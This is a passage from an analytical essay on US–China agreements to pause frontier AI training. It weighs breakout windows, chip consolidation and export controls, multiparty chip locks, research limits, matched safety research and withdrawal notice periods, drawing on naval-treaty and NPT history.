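The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which is close to the case in the second row. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a sixteenth of the compute gives about a quarter of the speed. With that difference in speed, his agreement between the United States and China would hold for eight or nine months instead of 18.9. Because these inputs are rough, the direction of the change is more informative than the exact number of months.

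Between full equals, a country that restarts in secret is ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. Gan therefore asks how long a lead a cheater would need for its breakout to be decisive. This is the question that divided Schell and Schelling. If a few weeks are enough, no agreement between equals can work. If the cheater needs Δ months of progress at the speed possible when the pause began, and it starts *d* months into the pause, the window *τ* satisfies

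2^(*d*/12) × (2^(*τ*/12) − 1) = 2^(Δ/12) − 1

The right-hand side of the equation is proportional to the progress the cheater needs. The left-hand side includes research speed, which has doubled for every year of the pause because both countries kept adding chips. With Δ and *d* both at 12, the equation gives 2^(*τ*/12) = 1.5, so *τ* is about 7 months and the agreement is close to its limit after only a year.

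Equal stakes, however, can help the agreement last. If the leader would get 60 per cent of strategic control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to gamble on a breakout, and the agreement ends at month 2.9. The most stable pair in his model would therefore expect similar shares from a race but differ greatly in how quickly they could win it, a combination that is hard for negotiators to find.

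### Limiting the chips as well as the training

Some terms would lengthen breakout time or help a victim respond sooner. A government that wants to keep its option to restart would give up much more under some of these terms than under others.

Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and ban larger ones. They would move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. Groups of up to 16 powerful chips, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, could stay outside. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the facilities until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips themselves.

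A hedger would lose little capacity by consolidating its chips in this way. It could still earn money from customers, and could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. But it could no longer start training in secret, and its rival would know where to strike, as in Schelling's objection to storing warheads centrally.

In Gan's model, a freeze on the total number of chips would hold the follower's catch-up time at 12 months. Without a freeze, if compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would end at month 10.9. But a freeze would also preserve whatever lead one side had when it signed. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each, and Japanese naval officers resented the ratio until their government left the treaty. China might also resent a ratio of one to sixteen.

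*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would not export large numbers of the most advanced chips to a state unless an international agency had found it compliant with the agency's safeguards. Members would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then add audits and security features on the chips. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain is easier to control than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

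He also argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly make them obsolete. This gives companies competing at the frontier a good reason to stay in the scheme. The reason is weaker under a pause, because old chips don't become obsolete when the limit is fixed. A state with 100,000 of them could still exceed it.

Importers would lose the most under this arrangement, since their option to restart would depend on foreign suppliers. Belfield expects that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it, and that critics would call it as unequal as the NPT. China would lose less once it could make enough advanced chips itself. In Gan's example, slowing the growth of the follower's chips also delays the follower less than better secrecy does. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate at which it learns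 from the leader adds 2.9 months.

The strictest feature Belfield discusses is multiparty control, under which chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. A hedger could no longer restart alone. But if China trained a model on hidden chips without such locks, the United States would also need China's approval to restart in response, which would remove the deterrence that both Schell and Gan rely on. The parties could agree to unlock the chips when inspectors confirmed a violation, but then a false alarm, or a dispute over what counts as confirmation, could end the pause.

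### Limiting research and matching safety work

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistle-blower programmes, and inspectors would look for unapproved methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. Whistle-blowers might be the most valuable of these checks, as Schelling's refrigerator example suggests, because a new algorithm is even easier to hide than plutonium.

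Under this rule, a hedger's researchers would lose practice or move to other work, much as weapons designers do when a programme stops. That would slow both a cheater's breakout and an honest government's response to cheating. The rule would also be hard to apply fairly, since work on making existing models cheaper to run may help people train new ones.

Matched safety research would leave the option to restart almost intact. Gan proposes that both countries commit to the same amount of research on making AI safe and let inspectors verify it. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, this reduces the chance of a catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in his game. This raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, reduces the shortest workable response window from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and allows the agreement to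 hold until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

The follower's catch-up time doesn't change. The agreement lasts longer because each country has more to lose by breaking it and is willing to pay more for inspections. The gain would disappear if verifying the safety work raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it safer in some respects and more useful in others, so a hedger could keep its engineers in practice by classifying such work as safety research.

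Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect of the terms Gan tests. Halving its cost extends the agreement to month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. By then, a breakout could not succeed before the leader's scheduled restart. Halving the cost would also let rivals with equal compute begin a pause, though by Gan's formula their agreement would last only about five months. Inspections take away a hedger's chance to cheat undetected. If Coe and Vaynman are right that the secrets inspections reveal matter more than the money spent on them, a cheaper inspection would help only if it also revealed less.

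### Notice before leaving

An agreement can also require states to give notice before they restart. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is fairly short. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a dataset he cites require longer notice.

A hedger would have to wait four months before restarting. It might prefer this rule to having no legal way out, and Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own policy. If the departing state honours the notice period, its rival can use that time to prepare and restart on the same day, so neither gets a head start. A state that cheats in secret would give no notice, so the rule doesn't help inspectors find it sooner.

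States have sometimes interpreted notice periods to suit themselves. North Korea suspended its 1993 withdrawal from the NPT one day before the three-month notice period ended. When it resumed the withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still built a bomb.

In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington naval treaty. Its designers planned the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built, during the notice period, and work on the hull began in November 1937. A country leaving an AI agreement could similarly spend four months preparing its data and building new data centres without breaking any rule until it began training. Its rival would have strong reason to do the same.
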